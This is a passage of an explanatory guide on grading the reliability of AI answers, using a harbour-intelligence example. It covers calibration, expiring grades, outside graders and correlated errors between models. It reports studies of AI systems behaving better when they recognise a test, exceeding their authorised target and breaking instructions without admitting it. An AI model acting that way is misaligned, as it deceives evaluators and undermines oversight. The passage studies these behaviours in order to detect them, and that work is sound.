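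A harder problem arises if a system behaves differently when it recognises a test. Suppose it recognises 70% of tests, and follows its instructions 99% of the time in those and 80% of the time otherwise. Its test record is 0.7 × 99% + 0.3 × 80% = 93.3%, but in ordinary use it follows its instructions only 80% of the time. More tests of the same kind would only make the grader more certain of the wrong figure. The system need not intend to deceive, because training may have rewarded good behaviour on problems that look like tests. The effect is similar to Tucker's case of a hostile source who supplies easily checked truths before an important lie, since in both cases the checked reports are unlike the one that matters.

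Someone should also check a sample of the system's answers from ordinary use. If the system scores 93% in tests but 80% on the same kinds of task in use, the grader should base the reliability letter on the 80%. Until this check is done, the grader should mark the letter "tests only".

### How long a record stays valid

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines more than 50 tests into an index of AI capability. GPT-4 led the index for 352 days, until February 2024. Epoch found that 17 models held first place between then and June 2026, for a median of about seven weeks each. Some beat the previous leader by too little to be statistically significant, so clearly better models arrive slightly less often than the seven-week figure suggests.

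The lead in factual accuracy also changed quickly. Artificial Analysis ranked Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first in April 2026, Claude Fable 5 first in August, and GPT-6 Astra first by September, with a score of 44. A revision of the test in October removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores although the models had not changed. Gemini 4 Carbon led after the revision with 54. A grade should therefore be recorded with the versions of both the model and the test.

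A model's record remains valid after another model overtakes it, as long as headquarters keeps using the same version in the same configuration. The record stops applying when headquarters switches to the new leader. If analysts could check five ordinary answers a week and switched models every seven weeks, they would have 35 checked answers for each model. If 32 were correct, the calculation used for the informant would give a range from 0.78 to 0.97, which is too wide to separate a good system from a mediocre one. Tests can rebuild a record within days, but gathering enough evidence from ordinary use takes longer than many models stay in first place.

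An old version's record can also be a very poor guide to a new version. OpenAI's announcement of Astra reports a test of whether a model would go beyond its authorised target when facing a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without the safeguards of the released product, and Astra in none. OpenAI was testing its own models, and even 100 runs without a failure would be compatible with a failure rate of about 3%. Still, a user who gave Astra Sol's letter grade would probably have been far too suspicious of it. An old record can also be too favourable. On the general tasks, some of the most recent models that Rabanser and colleagues tested were worse at telling their successes from their failures.

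### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Mistake it prevents | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Separate grades by subject | Trusting a system on a subject where it is weak | Fewer checked answers for each grade |
| A grade for one version, with an expiry date | Using an old record for a system that has changed | Regular retesting |
| F after every major update | Assuming that the new version is as good as the old one | Ignoring relevant evidence |

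Separate grades by subject would most help the analyst who asks about small freighters, because neither of the other remedies would reveal the 60%. They are also more practical for AI systems than for informants. AA-Omniscience has 6,000 questions, or about 143 per topic, which is enough to estimate a score of 60% to within about 8 percentage points. The 600 questions published with the 2025 paper include only about 14 per topic, which widens the margin to about 26 points. Jackson and colleagues therefore warn against using the public questions to judge individual subjects. Users must also be able to recognise the divisions. An analyst can tell whether a ship belongs to a large line, but may not know whether the training data contained much about it.

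The expiry date matters most when users can't see what has changed. A developer may alter the instructions or tools without renaming the product, and a system that answers from memory will become less accurate about the port as schedules change. When a change is known, the grade should end as soon as the change takes effect, without waiting for the expiry date.

Giving an F after each major update is honest, but the old version's results are usually some guide to the new one. A grader can keep them and give them less weight. Suppose the old version was right on 90 of 100 checked answers and the new one on 7 of its first 10. These are the estimates under the same calculation as for the informant:

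| Treatment of the old record | Estimated accuracy of the new version |
|---|---|
| Counts in full | 0.88 |
| Counts as 9 correct out of 10 | 0.77 |
| Does not count | 0.67 |

The right weight depends on how much earlier updates changed the results, which a developer could measure from its past versions. An F is better when the update replaces the model itself and nobody has rerun the tests. After new tests, the grader can replace the F with a provisional letter.

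A useful entry for the system at headquarters might then read: "Large lines B, small freighters C. September version, standard instructions, web search on. 400 answers checked, 60 from ordinary use. Answers 85% of questions. Expires 30 November." This entry is much longer than one letter, but a program could show each analyst only the grade that applies to the question.

### A proposal for security checkpoints

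*Risk, Trust, and Bias* (Lai, Oliveira and colleagues, 2020) proposes using the Admiralty Code in software that helps officers check travellers' identities. The grades apply mainly to the software's inputs, such as a passport, rather than to the software itself. A passport's reliability as a source depends on factors such as the issuing country, the type of chip and the number of security features. Credibility describes the result of checking the passport.

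In one of their examples, a document from a source of low reliability passes a highly credible check, and they conclude that it is very likely valid. This corresponds to an E1 report. However, their definition of credibility includes trustworthiness, which already combines source reliability with data credibility, so an officer who also applied the source grade would count the source twice. Their experiments concern artificial training data and bias in face recognition, and don't show whether officers would use the grades consistently.

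Lai and colleagues also cite a rule for when to accept a system's answer without checking it, which would work with a letter grade for the system itself. The user should accept the answer if its probability of being correct is greater than 1 − *C*ᵥ/*C*ₐ, where *C*ᵥ is the cost of checking and *C*ₐ is the cost of accepting a wrong answer. If a wasted patrol costs ten times as much as sending someone to look at the quay, the threshold is 1 − 1/10 = 90%. Headquarters would send the patrol ship without checking if it used the system's overall score of 91.5%, but would look at the quay first if it used the system's 60% score on small freighters.

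## Rating a single AI claim: the system's own confidence and an outside grade

An analyst can't tell from a score of 60% on small freighters whether today's answer, that the *Marisol* will sail on Friday, is correct. Under the Admiralty Code, someone other than the source grades each report, and an informant doesn't get a better grade by insisting that he is certain. An AI system can attach a confidence figure to every answer. Headquarters has to decide whether that figure deserves any weight and what an outside grader can add.

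### Four ways to get a confidence figure

The simplest way to get the system's own confidence is to ask for a percentage along with its answer. Any user can do this, but small models often give useless figures. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes models with three to nine billion parameters that give near-maximum confidence figures more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right.

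Another way to measure the model's confidence is to use the probabilities it calculates as it writes. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. If "Friday" has a probability of 0.7 after "The ship will sail on", a tester can use 0.7 as the confidence. Many companies don't give users these figures. The figures are also misleading when a model reasons at length before answering. The reasoning has usually already reached "Friday", so the probability of "Friday" in the final line is close to 1 even if the reasoning was shaky.

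A user can also ask the same question ten times and count the answers. If seven of the ten are "Friday", that would give a confidence of 0.7. Differing answers are good evidence that the model is guessing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that was asked three times for Kalai's birthday and gave three different dates, none of them in autumn, when his birthday falls. Getting the same answer each time is weaker evidence that the answer is correct, since a model that learned an old timetable may say "Friday" every time.

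Finally, researchers can train a probe, a small statistical program that predicts from the model's internal activity whether an answer is right. To do this, they need access to that activity and a set of answers already marked right or wrong.

Only the stated percentage is literally a report, but all four figures come from the system, and none adds evidence about the ship.

### Calibration and the Brier score on ten answers

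Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and results, for an AI system as for Samet's graders. If a system is well calibrated, about 70% of the answers it gives at 70% confidence should be right. To test this, researchers group its answers by stated confidence and measure the gap in each group between the average confidence and the share of right answers. The calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by group size.

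The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability that each answer is right and the result, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. At 80% confidence, a right answer scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and a wrong one scores (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. On average, a system gets its best score by stating its true chance of being right.

Neither measure shows directly whether the system's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Researchers measure this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance.

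Suppose the system answers ten questions about small freighters. It gets four of the first five right and one of the last five. The table shows how four sets of confidence figures would score on those ten answers.

| Stated confidence | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% every time | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 80% on the first five, 20% on the last five | 0 | 0.16 | 0.80 |
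| 90% every time | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| 95% on the first five, 85% on the last five | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.80 |

A system that gives 50% every time is perfectly calibrated here, but its figures can't help an analyst with time to check only five answers choose which five. Five picked at random will contain two or three mistakes on average. If the system instead rates each answer 80% or 20%, the analyst can check the five rated 20% and catch four of the five mistakes. If it gave 95% and 85% in place of 80% and 20%, the figures would be far too high, but the analyst could use them just as well to choose, and headquarters could correct them once it knew the system's record.

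Ten answers illustrate the arithmetic but are too few to judge a system. A perfectly calibrated system that assigns 80% confidence to each of five answers will get exactly four right only 41% of the time.

The same split between calibration and discrimination appears in real results. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, compared several confidence figures for one small model on questions that require combining facts from different paragraphs. The model answered 63% of the questions correctly.

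| Source of the figure | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated percentage | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Token probability of the answer | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| Probe | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.55 |

The calibration error of the stated percentages equals the share of wrong answers, so the model must have claimed near certainty almost every time. The probe had learned roughly how often the model was right, but hardly anything about which answers were right. Its results look much better than the stated percentages, but giving "63%" for every answer would have earned a Brier score of 0.23. The token probabilities were badly calibrated, but they would have been the best guide to which answers to check.

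### How well calibrated the models are

In the preregistered study *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. The models' average stated confidence was 88%, but their answers were right 79% of the time. The models were most overconfident on hard questions and were underconfident on easy ones, such as school science.

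In one set of questions with several levels of difficulty, the models guessed a person's age at death from sex and current age, then stated the chance that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. Official life tables supplied the true chance. On the hardest level, within one year, the models' confidence averaged 34%, while the true figure was just under 10%. Reasoning models did much better overall, with a calibration error of 0.04 against 0.15 for ordinary chat models.

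This pattern is a problem for headquarters because, if small freighters are a hard subject for the system, its confidence figures will probably be most inflated for the ships the analyst needs them for. An average over all ships could still look fine, because underconfidence about the large lines would offset overconfidence about the *Marisol*.

*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested somewhat newer models and found large differences between them. It gave 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, three times each. The questions covered physical reasoning, exact arithmetic, single words from well-known books, and facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, at 0.103, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had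 the worst, at 0.367. Guessing among four options and stating 25% confidence would score 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse.

ffrench-Constant and colleagues treat the Brier score as a measure of calibration, but it also rewards accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right on 82.7% of the questions, so stating that figure every time would have earned it 0.143. Its actual score was clearly better, which means it could tell some of its good answers from its bad ones. That may have been fairly easy in this test, since arithmetic and the colour of a kiosk are obviously different kinds of question. Sorting right from wrong among a hundred similar questions about sailing dates is harder. The test also left out newer models such as GPT-6 Astra.

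The human comparison was one volunteer with internet access and one minute per question. The volunteer scored 0.105, level with the best models, but one person's score doesn't show how people in general would do.

Most users never ask for a percentage, so they have to judge the system's confidence by its wording. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, asked five openly available models 142 factual questions, each in a clear version and in one that left out the person or thing it was about. About three-quarters of the wrong answers contained no hedge such as "I think" or "might". Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time and unhedged ones 40%, but hedging separated wrong answers from right ones only slightly better than chance (AUROC 0.56).

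When the question left out who or what it was about, the models asked for clarification or declined to answer about a third of the time and guessed the rest of the time. Of those guesses, 52% were wrong, compared with 39% of answers to clear questions, yet the wrong guesses contained hedges only slightly more often. An analyst who types "When does she sail?" without naming the ship may get a date for a different ship, stated with confidence.

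### Confidence as willingness to stand by an answer

A stated percentage may not estimate accuracy at all. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested this by having a model answer a question and rate its confidence without knowing what would follow. The model then saw its answer again and chose either to send it to a user or to reply "I don't know."

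If confidence measured only the chance of being right, it should predict that choice about as well as it predicts correctness. In four non-reasoning models on two tests, the percentages predicted the choice much better than they predicted correctness, with a median AUROC gap of 0.20. The median gap for token probabilities was only 0.02. Token probabilities also separated right answers from wrong ones better, with AUROCs from 0.62 to 0.80, compared with 0.51 to 0.68 for the percentages. Kumaran found a similar pattern for stated confidence in four reasoning models.

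He also examined the internal activity of two of the models. The activity just after a model answered predicted whether it would later stand by the answer, and in one of the models, when he changed that activity, the choice changed too. This makes it less likely that the result is a quirk of how he worded the questions.

The figure carries some information, since the models withdrew wrong answers more often than right ones in every test. But while 95% from such a system indicates how firmly it maintains an answer, users still have to learn from experience how often answers with that rating are right, just as headquarters must with an informant who vouches for his own report.

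### Why a system may learn to sound sure

Tests that count only correct answers reward guessing, and such tests are the norm. Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular tests in 2025 and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". Developers choose and adjust models partly by their scores on such tests.

According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), the people who compare answers during training also often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so a model can earn a higher reward by sounding sure.

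A later experiment by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, showed what this costs. They gave four leading models 4,326 short factual questions and then added a simple safeguard. Each model answered twice, compared the two answers, and declined to answer if they disagreed. These percentages follow from the published scores:

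| Model | Right | Wrong | Right with safeguard | Wrong with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The safeguard removed between a third and two-thirds of the mistakes, but every model also lost some right answers. A leaderboard that counts only right answers would therefore rank each model lower for using it.

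Their remedy is to tell the model the penalty for a wrong answer. If a wrong answer loses *L* points, a model that is right with probability *p* should answer only if *p* − *L*(1 − *p*) > 0, or equivalently *p* > *L*/(1 + *L*). With a penalty of 3, the model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure. When told of penalties of 3 and 9, all four models still answered too often. Without the safeguard, their total scores were negative, so they would have scored higher by never answering. The researchers, most of whom have worked at OpenAI, could detect this overconfidence from the models' decisions to answer, without needing a stated percentage.

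### Training for calibrated confidence

Damani and colleagues built the Brier score into the training itself. Ordinary training of a reasoning model gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. They had the model state a confidence *q* as well, and subtracted the squared error of that figure:

reward = 1 − (*q* − 1)² if the answer is right, and −*q*² if it is wrong

A wrong answer at 90% now loses 0.81, while the same answer at 20% loses only 0.04. The model earns the most on average by giving the most likely answer and stating its true chance of being right. If that chance is *p*, the average reward is *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*², which rises with *p*. An answer that is sure to be wrong, stated at 0%, avoids the penalty but earns 0. Some other scoring rules can favor deliberate mistakes. With a logarithmic penalty, an honest 50% answer would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average,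 so the model would do better with a deliberately wrong answer at 0%.

After this training, the small model from the earlier comparison answered 62% of the questions correctly, almost as many as before, and its calibration error fell from 0.37 to 0.03. On six other sets of unfamiliar questions, ordinary training raised the error from 0.40 to 0.46, but the error was 0.21 after training with the new reward.

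The improvement was mostly in calibration. On the familiar questions, the AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.69, but the Brier score of 0.21 is only a little better than the 0.24 the model would have scored with a constant confidence of 62%. The trained model's confidence matched its average accuracy well but was only moderately good at separating right answers from wrong ones. The model had seven billion parameters, making it much smaller than the leading models.

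Later work tries to improve the method. *RL-ARC* (2026) uses the model's confidence in its reasoning as well as in its final answer. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that a model that starts training by nearly always reporting 95% confidence rarely produces a lower figure, so the training can seldom reward one. The paper proposes first teaching the model to use a wider range of figures.

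OpenAI trained a different kind of self-report, described in *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025). After its answer, a version of GPT-5 Thinking wrote a second text listing its instructions, whether it had followed them and where it was unsure. The training rewarded this text only for honesty, and an admission could not lower the reward for the answer. In one example, the model had to alternate sentences of 12 and 18 words. It wrote the required numbers after its sentences although the sentences had different lengths, then reported in the second text that it had failed.

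Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to admit it in 4.4% of cases on average. That would be about 9% of its failures if it broke instructions in half of the cases, but 44% if it did so in a tenth of them. OpenAI, which was testing its own model on a limited scale, found that nearly all the missed cases came from confusion rather than concealment. This limit matters for the *Marisol* because a confession could reveal that the system never opened the port's notice, but not that the date is wrong if nothing in the system registers the mistake.

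### How readers respond to stated confidence

Readers respond to a system's confidence, though not always usefully. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' confidence in their own decisions was 0.2 to 0.4 points higher on a seven-point scale when the AI's certainty was high. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) summarises work by Rechkemmer and Yin in which stated confidence changed what people believed about an AI's answers, but the accuracy they had seen more strongly affected whether they accepted its advice. That is reassuring if readers get to see the results, but an analyst at headquarters may never hear whether the ship sailed.

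The way a product displays uncertainty also matters, because a confidence figure can reduce the checking it should prompt. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), a large experiment, compared uncertainty marks on single words, marks on the links between statements, and one rating for the whole answer. Marks on single words made people agree with the AI more often without helping them find its errors. Marks on the links between statements led people to click fewer sources and run fewer searches, apparently because they relied on the marks instead.

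Longer explanations can have a similar effect. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, with 301 participants, in which longer explanations raised people's confidence in an answer but didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

*When Should I Trust This?* (2026) notes that people differ widely in what they take phrases such as "very confident" to mean. Samet found the same problem with "fairly reliable". Percentages avoid this problem, although some readers find them harder to act on.

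### Getting a grade from outside

A human checker can get evidence that the system never had, for example by calling the harbour office. The main drawback is the time this takes, but checkers also make mistakes. In the study by Sadi and colleagues, two raters agreed on 92.5% of the answers that both marked for correctness. But both marked every reply that only asked for the missing information as wrong, although their own rules counted such replies as declining to answer. Because they made the same error, their high agreement did not reveal it. A later review, done with AI help, changed 247 of the 1,420 labels.

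A source check is narrower and usually takes less work. The checker opens the document that the system cites and confirms that it exists, is current and gives Friday as the date. This catches invented references, as long as the checker tries to open them. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites evidence that fake references and rich formatting sway both human and model graders. But if the port's notice is wrong, both the system and the checker will repeat its mistake. The check shows only that the system read the notice correctly, so the notice still needs its own grade.

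The cheapest way to grade large numbers of answers is with a second model, but the choice of model matters a great deal. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) compared model graders on hard cases using kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.875, while three OpenAI models averaged 0.467. If the two verdicts were equally common, those figures would correspond to about 94% and 73% agreement.

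Suppose graders were right that often about single claims, and their mistakes were independent of the system's. If an answer about a small freighter starts with a 60% chance of being right, the better grader's approval would raise that to 96%, but the weaker grader's would raise it only to 80%.

Researchers have found several biases in model graders, and headquarters can guard against most of them by controlling what the grader sees:

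| What sways the grader | Precaution |
|---|---|
| The position of an answer in a list | Grade one claim at a time |
| Length | Submit the bare claim, without the explanation |
| An answer from its own family of models | Use a grader from another developer |
| A label naming the author | Remove the label |
| What the majority believes | Hide other graders' verdicts |
| References and formatting | Strip the formatting and check the references separately |

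In the same 2026 comparison, all 21 graders tested for a preference for longer answers showed very little of it, though only under one set of instructions. Another approach is to correct the grader's figures afterwards. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) treats each bias as a calibration error on one group of answers, such as overconfidence in answers from the grader's own family, and corrects for many groups at once.

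A model grader may not be fully independent of the model it grades. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found that model graders' ratings of another model's behaviour matched that model's self-description in a way that human ratings of the same behaviour did not. Using several model graders would not remove a bias they all share.

### What each rating is good for

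The best argument for the self-report is that it draws on information nobody outside the system can see. "The *Marisol* sails on Friday" and "The *Estrella* sails on Friday" read alike, but if asked each question ten times, the system might answer "Friday" every time for the *Marisol* and only four times for the *Estrella*. The confidence figure is also available immediately for every claim, including those nobody has time to check.

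However, the same fault can cause both a wrong answer and high confidence in it. A system that learned last year's timetable will give the old date, and it has no information that would lower its confidence. Training may also have rewarded it for sounding sure, and Kumaran's results suggest that the stated percentage partly measures something other than accuracy. An outside grader who has this week's timetable notice can catch the error, whatever confidence the system stated.

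When someone can check the fact, readers should therefore use the outside grade to decide whether to believe an answer. The system's own confidence is more useful for choosing which answers to check. It doesn't need to be calibrated for this, as long as it is lower on wrong answers than on right ones. Interpreting it also requires outside checks, because only a record of outcomes can show how often the system is right when it reports 95% confidence.

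### Recording both and scoring the self-report

A workable procedure for headquarters would keep the two ratings separate, for the same reason that the Admiralty Code separates the letter from the number:

1. Split the answer into single claims. "The port's notice lists Friday" and "the ship will sail on Friday" can have different grades.
2. Ask for a percentage in the same words every time, and record it before anyone checks the claim.
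3. Have the grader judge the claim without seeing that percentage, and record what the grader looked at.
4. When the outcome is known, enter it beside both ratings.
5. Check some confident answers at random. If staff check only the doubtful ones, they will never find out how often the system is sure and wrong.

After 200 answers about small freighters, the record might look like this. The last column uses the same calculation as for the informant's reports.

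| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Figure to use instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 100 | 80 | 0.79 |
| 75% | 60 | 42 | 0.69 |
| 50% | 40 | 20 | 0.50 |

The system was right 142 times, or 71%. Taken literally, its own percentages had a Brier score of 0.205, barely better than the 0.206 it would have received for saying "71%" every time. However, the answers it gave higher percentages were right more often, and using the corrected figures improves the score to 0.193. Staff should confirm that improvement on later answers, since a correction always looks good on the data that produced it. They should also start a new table when the developer changes the model.

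On Tuesday the system gives the *Marisol*'s Friday sailing a probability of 95%. The analyst treats this as 79%, but headquarters requires 90% to send the patrol ship without a further check. A colleague who hasn't seen the figure then phones the harbour office. If such calls confirm 90% of the system's right answers and 20% of its wrong ones, the likelihood ratio of a confirmation is 4.5. A clerk's confirmation of Friday would then raise the odds from 3.8 to 1 to 17 to 1, and the probability to 94%, which is enough to send the ship. If the system got its date from the same clerk's notice, the call adds much less evidence, and the analyst should still send someone to look at the quay.

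## Whether agreement between AI systems counts as confirmation

Suppose the analyst, instead of phoning the harbour office, asks a second AI system from a different company, and it also says that the *Marisol* will sail on Friday. The grader can give the first answer a 1 only if certain that the second system's date has a separate origin. The systems may come from different companies and still have got the date from the same page. Until someone finds out whether they did, the first answer can get a 2 at best.

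### How two systems make the same mistake

Different developers train their models on much of the same public text. If last year's timetable is on dozens of websites and this year's is on only one, two models may both have learned the old one.

A developer may also train a model on another model's answers, so that the new model picks up the old one's mistakes. Outsiders often can't tell when this has happened. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared Google's text-unicorn with Palmyra X v3, from the company Writer. The two models gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong. The researchers knew of no public statement linking the two. One model could have learned from the other, or both could derive from the same earlier model.

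Systems that search the web may find the same page, especially on a subject that few people write about, such as a small freighter. An AI system may also have written that page. Suppose one system gives a shipping newsletter the wrong date, the newsletter prints it, and a second system cites the newsletter. In this case of circular reporting, the second answer looks better supported because it includes a link, but its date comes entirely from the first system's mistake.

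### Measuring shared mistakes

Overall agreement is a poor measure of shared error, because accurate models agree whenever both are right. As Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, point out, two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions. If each question has four options, they will also choose the same wrong option on 0.1 × 0.1 × 1/3 = 0.3% of questions, so chance agreement is 81.3%. Goel and colleagues' measure of similarity corrects for this:

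similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two models actually agree on 90% of questions, their similarity is (0.900 − 0.813)/(1 − 0.813), or about 0.46. Independent models score 0, and models that always agree score 1. The full version uses the probability each model assigns to every option instead of only its final choice.

Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models got wrong, and counted how often the two wrong answers matched. They used results from two public leaderboards:

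| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM, from Stanford | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

The HELM questions had three wrong options each, while most of the Hugging Face questions had nine. Models from the same company shared somewhat more mistakes. Accurate models also shared more mistakes with each other, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Goel and colleagues found the same trend among 130 models, comparing each model only with those from other developers. An analyst who picks the two most accurate systems may therefore get unusually similar errors from them.

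If one wrong option is especially plausible, otherwise unrelated models will tend to choose it, so random choice is too low a baseline for shared errors. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, allowed for this in a study of 38 models. For each pair, they used the other 36 models to estimate how likely a model was to choose each wrong answer. On average, pairs still shared modestly more failures than expected. Knowing whether a plausible wrong answer caused the overlap helps explain it, but matters little to a headquarters, because a mistake that both systems make independently is as misleading as a copied one.

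Errors in the tests are another possible explanation. If the official answer is wrong, two models that both give the right one will seem to share a mistake. *HLE-Verified* (2026) documents flaws of this kind in Humanity's Last Exam, a widely used set of very hard questions. But such errors probably don't account for most of the overlap. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), a study of rough numerical estimates, an audit flagged 5.5% of the questions as possibly having a wrong answer. Removing them changed the models' average error per question by only 5.3%. In one of the study's tests, averaging the estimates of 15 models didn't reduce their bias, although independent biases would have shrunk to about a quarter of their original size.

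### What a second model's agreement is worth

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested three recent models from different companies: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. Each model chose the better answer in each of 400 pairs. On average, the models were right 92% of the time. If their errors were independent, a second model would be wrong on about 8% of the pairs that the first got wrong, but it was wrong on 64% of them.

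If two such models, each right 92% of the time, judge 1,000 pairs, the first is wrong on 80. With the observed overlap, the second is also wrong on 64% of those, or 51, and the models agree on all 51 because there are only two options. The second model's other 29 mistakes are on pairs that the first got right.

| Out of 1,000 pairs (rounded) | If errors were independent | With the observed overlap |
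|---|---|---|
| Both models right | 846 | 891 |
| One right and one wrong | 147 | 58 |
| Both wrong | 6 | 51 |
| Share of agreed answers that are right | 99.2% | 94.6% |

The second model agrees with 891 of the first model's 920 right answers, or 97%, and with 64% of its wrong ones, so its agreement has a likelihood ratio of 0.97/0.64, or about 1.5. If the models' errors were independent, the ratio would be 0.92/0.08 = 11.5.

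Disagreement between the models is much more informative than agreement. In the 58 cases where they differ, each is right half the time, so disagreement lowers the probability that the first model is right from 92% to 50%, while agreement raises it by less than three percentage points. A second system would therefore be more useful to headquarters for flagging possible errors than for confirming the first system's answers.

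The models' errors also overlapped on a harder set of 300 pairs about safety, where the three models averaged 71% accuracy. When one was wrong, another was also wrong 72% of the time. The likelihood ratio of a second model's agreement was therefore 1.2, but would be 2.4 if their errors were independent.

These ratios may not carry over to sailing dates, because two systems can both be wrong and still name different days. If they were wrong together as often as in the first test, but named the same wrong day only half the time, the ratio would be about 3. The choice of ratio could decide whether the patrol ship leaves port. The analyst's corrected probability for Friday was 79%, and headquarters requires 90%:

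| Likelihood ratio of the second system's agreement | Probability of a Friday sailing |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | 85% |
| 3 | 92% |
| 11.5 | 98% |

Headquarters should therefore measure the ratio on its own questions. It already has 200 checked answers about small freighters, 142 right and 58 wrong, and can ask the second system the same questions. If the second system repeats 128 of the right answers and 29 of the wrong ones, its agreement has a likelihood ratio of 0.90/0.50 = 1.8.

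### Adding more models

Because the models' errors are correlated, an additional vote helps less than an independent one would. Hossain and colleagues calculate how many independent models a panel of *n* models is equivalent to with the formula *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*), where *r* is the average correlation between the models' errors. For the three recent models, *r* was 0.56 in the first test, so they were equivalent to 1.4 independent models. The formula describes how much information the panel carries, but doesn't predict how often its majority will be right.

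A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but the models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so they often outvoted the others. A unanimous panel can also be wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) identified 160 questions that all 37 of its models got wrong, and on some of these, all 37 chose the same one of nine wrong options.

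Forecasts such as a sailing date may have the same problem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini across 568 forecasting questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Some of this correlation arises because a surprising outcome makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction, but that applies to people too, so it is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

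### Planted and recycled text

One false page can reach several chatbots within a day. In February 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain spent about 20 minutes writing a fake article that ranked technology journalists by how well they ate hot dogs, based on a championship he had made up. According to The Donut's *It’s surprisingly easy to ‘hack’ the leading AI chatbots* (2026), ChatGPT and Gemini were repeating it as fact within 24 hours, although Claude reportedly didn't. OECD's *ChatGPT and Gemini Spread Misinformation from Fabricated Blog* (2026) says Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, repeated it too. Someone who consulted ChatGPT, Gemini and AI Overviews could have got three matching answers, all based on Germain's article.

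Audits by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, suggest that web search made chatbots more exposed to such pages. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that the share of responses on news topics containing false information rose from 18% in 2024 to 35% in 2025. Over the same year, according to The Decoder, the chatbots went from declining 31% of questions to declining none. Among the questions they answered, the share therefore rose less, from about 26% to 35%. NewsGuard had also identified 966 AI-generated news sites, some with names resembling those of ordinary local or business outlets.

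Researchers disagree about how much of this is deliberate. *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a small peer-reviewed study, found little evidence that Russian propagandists had succeeded in steering chatbots by flooding the web. According to the study, many of the chatbots' references to Kremlin-linked sites resulted from "data voids", subjects on which credible pages are scarce. But two systems that rely on the only available page are not independent, whether or not it was written to influence them.

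Some newer results are better. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), reporters and NewsGuard researchers wrote 30 questions based on recent false stories from China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots did surprisingly well, though some AI search summaries warranted more caution. Journalists and fact-checkers had probably already examined many of these stories, so a chatbot could find a correction, but nobody is likely to publish a correction of a false sailing date for the *Marisol*.

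A link does not guarantee that an answer is sound either. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked chatbots whether Prince William had challenged the mayor of London over the city's priorities. One Gemini model correctly replied that there were no such reports, but then claimed that King Charles had intervened in London's affairs and cited fake news articles as evidence.

### When agreement carries more weight

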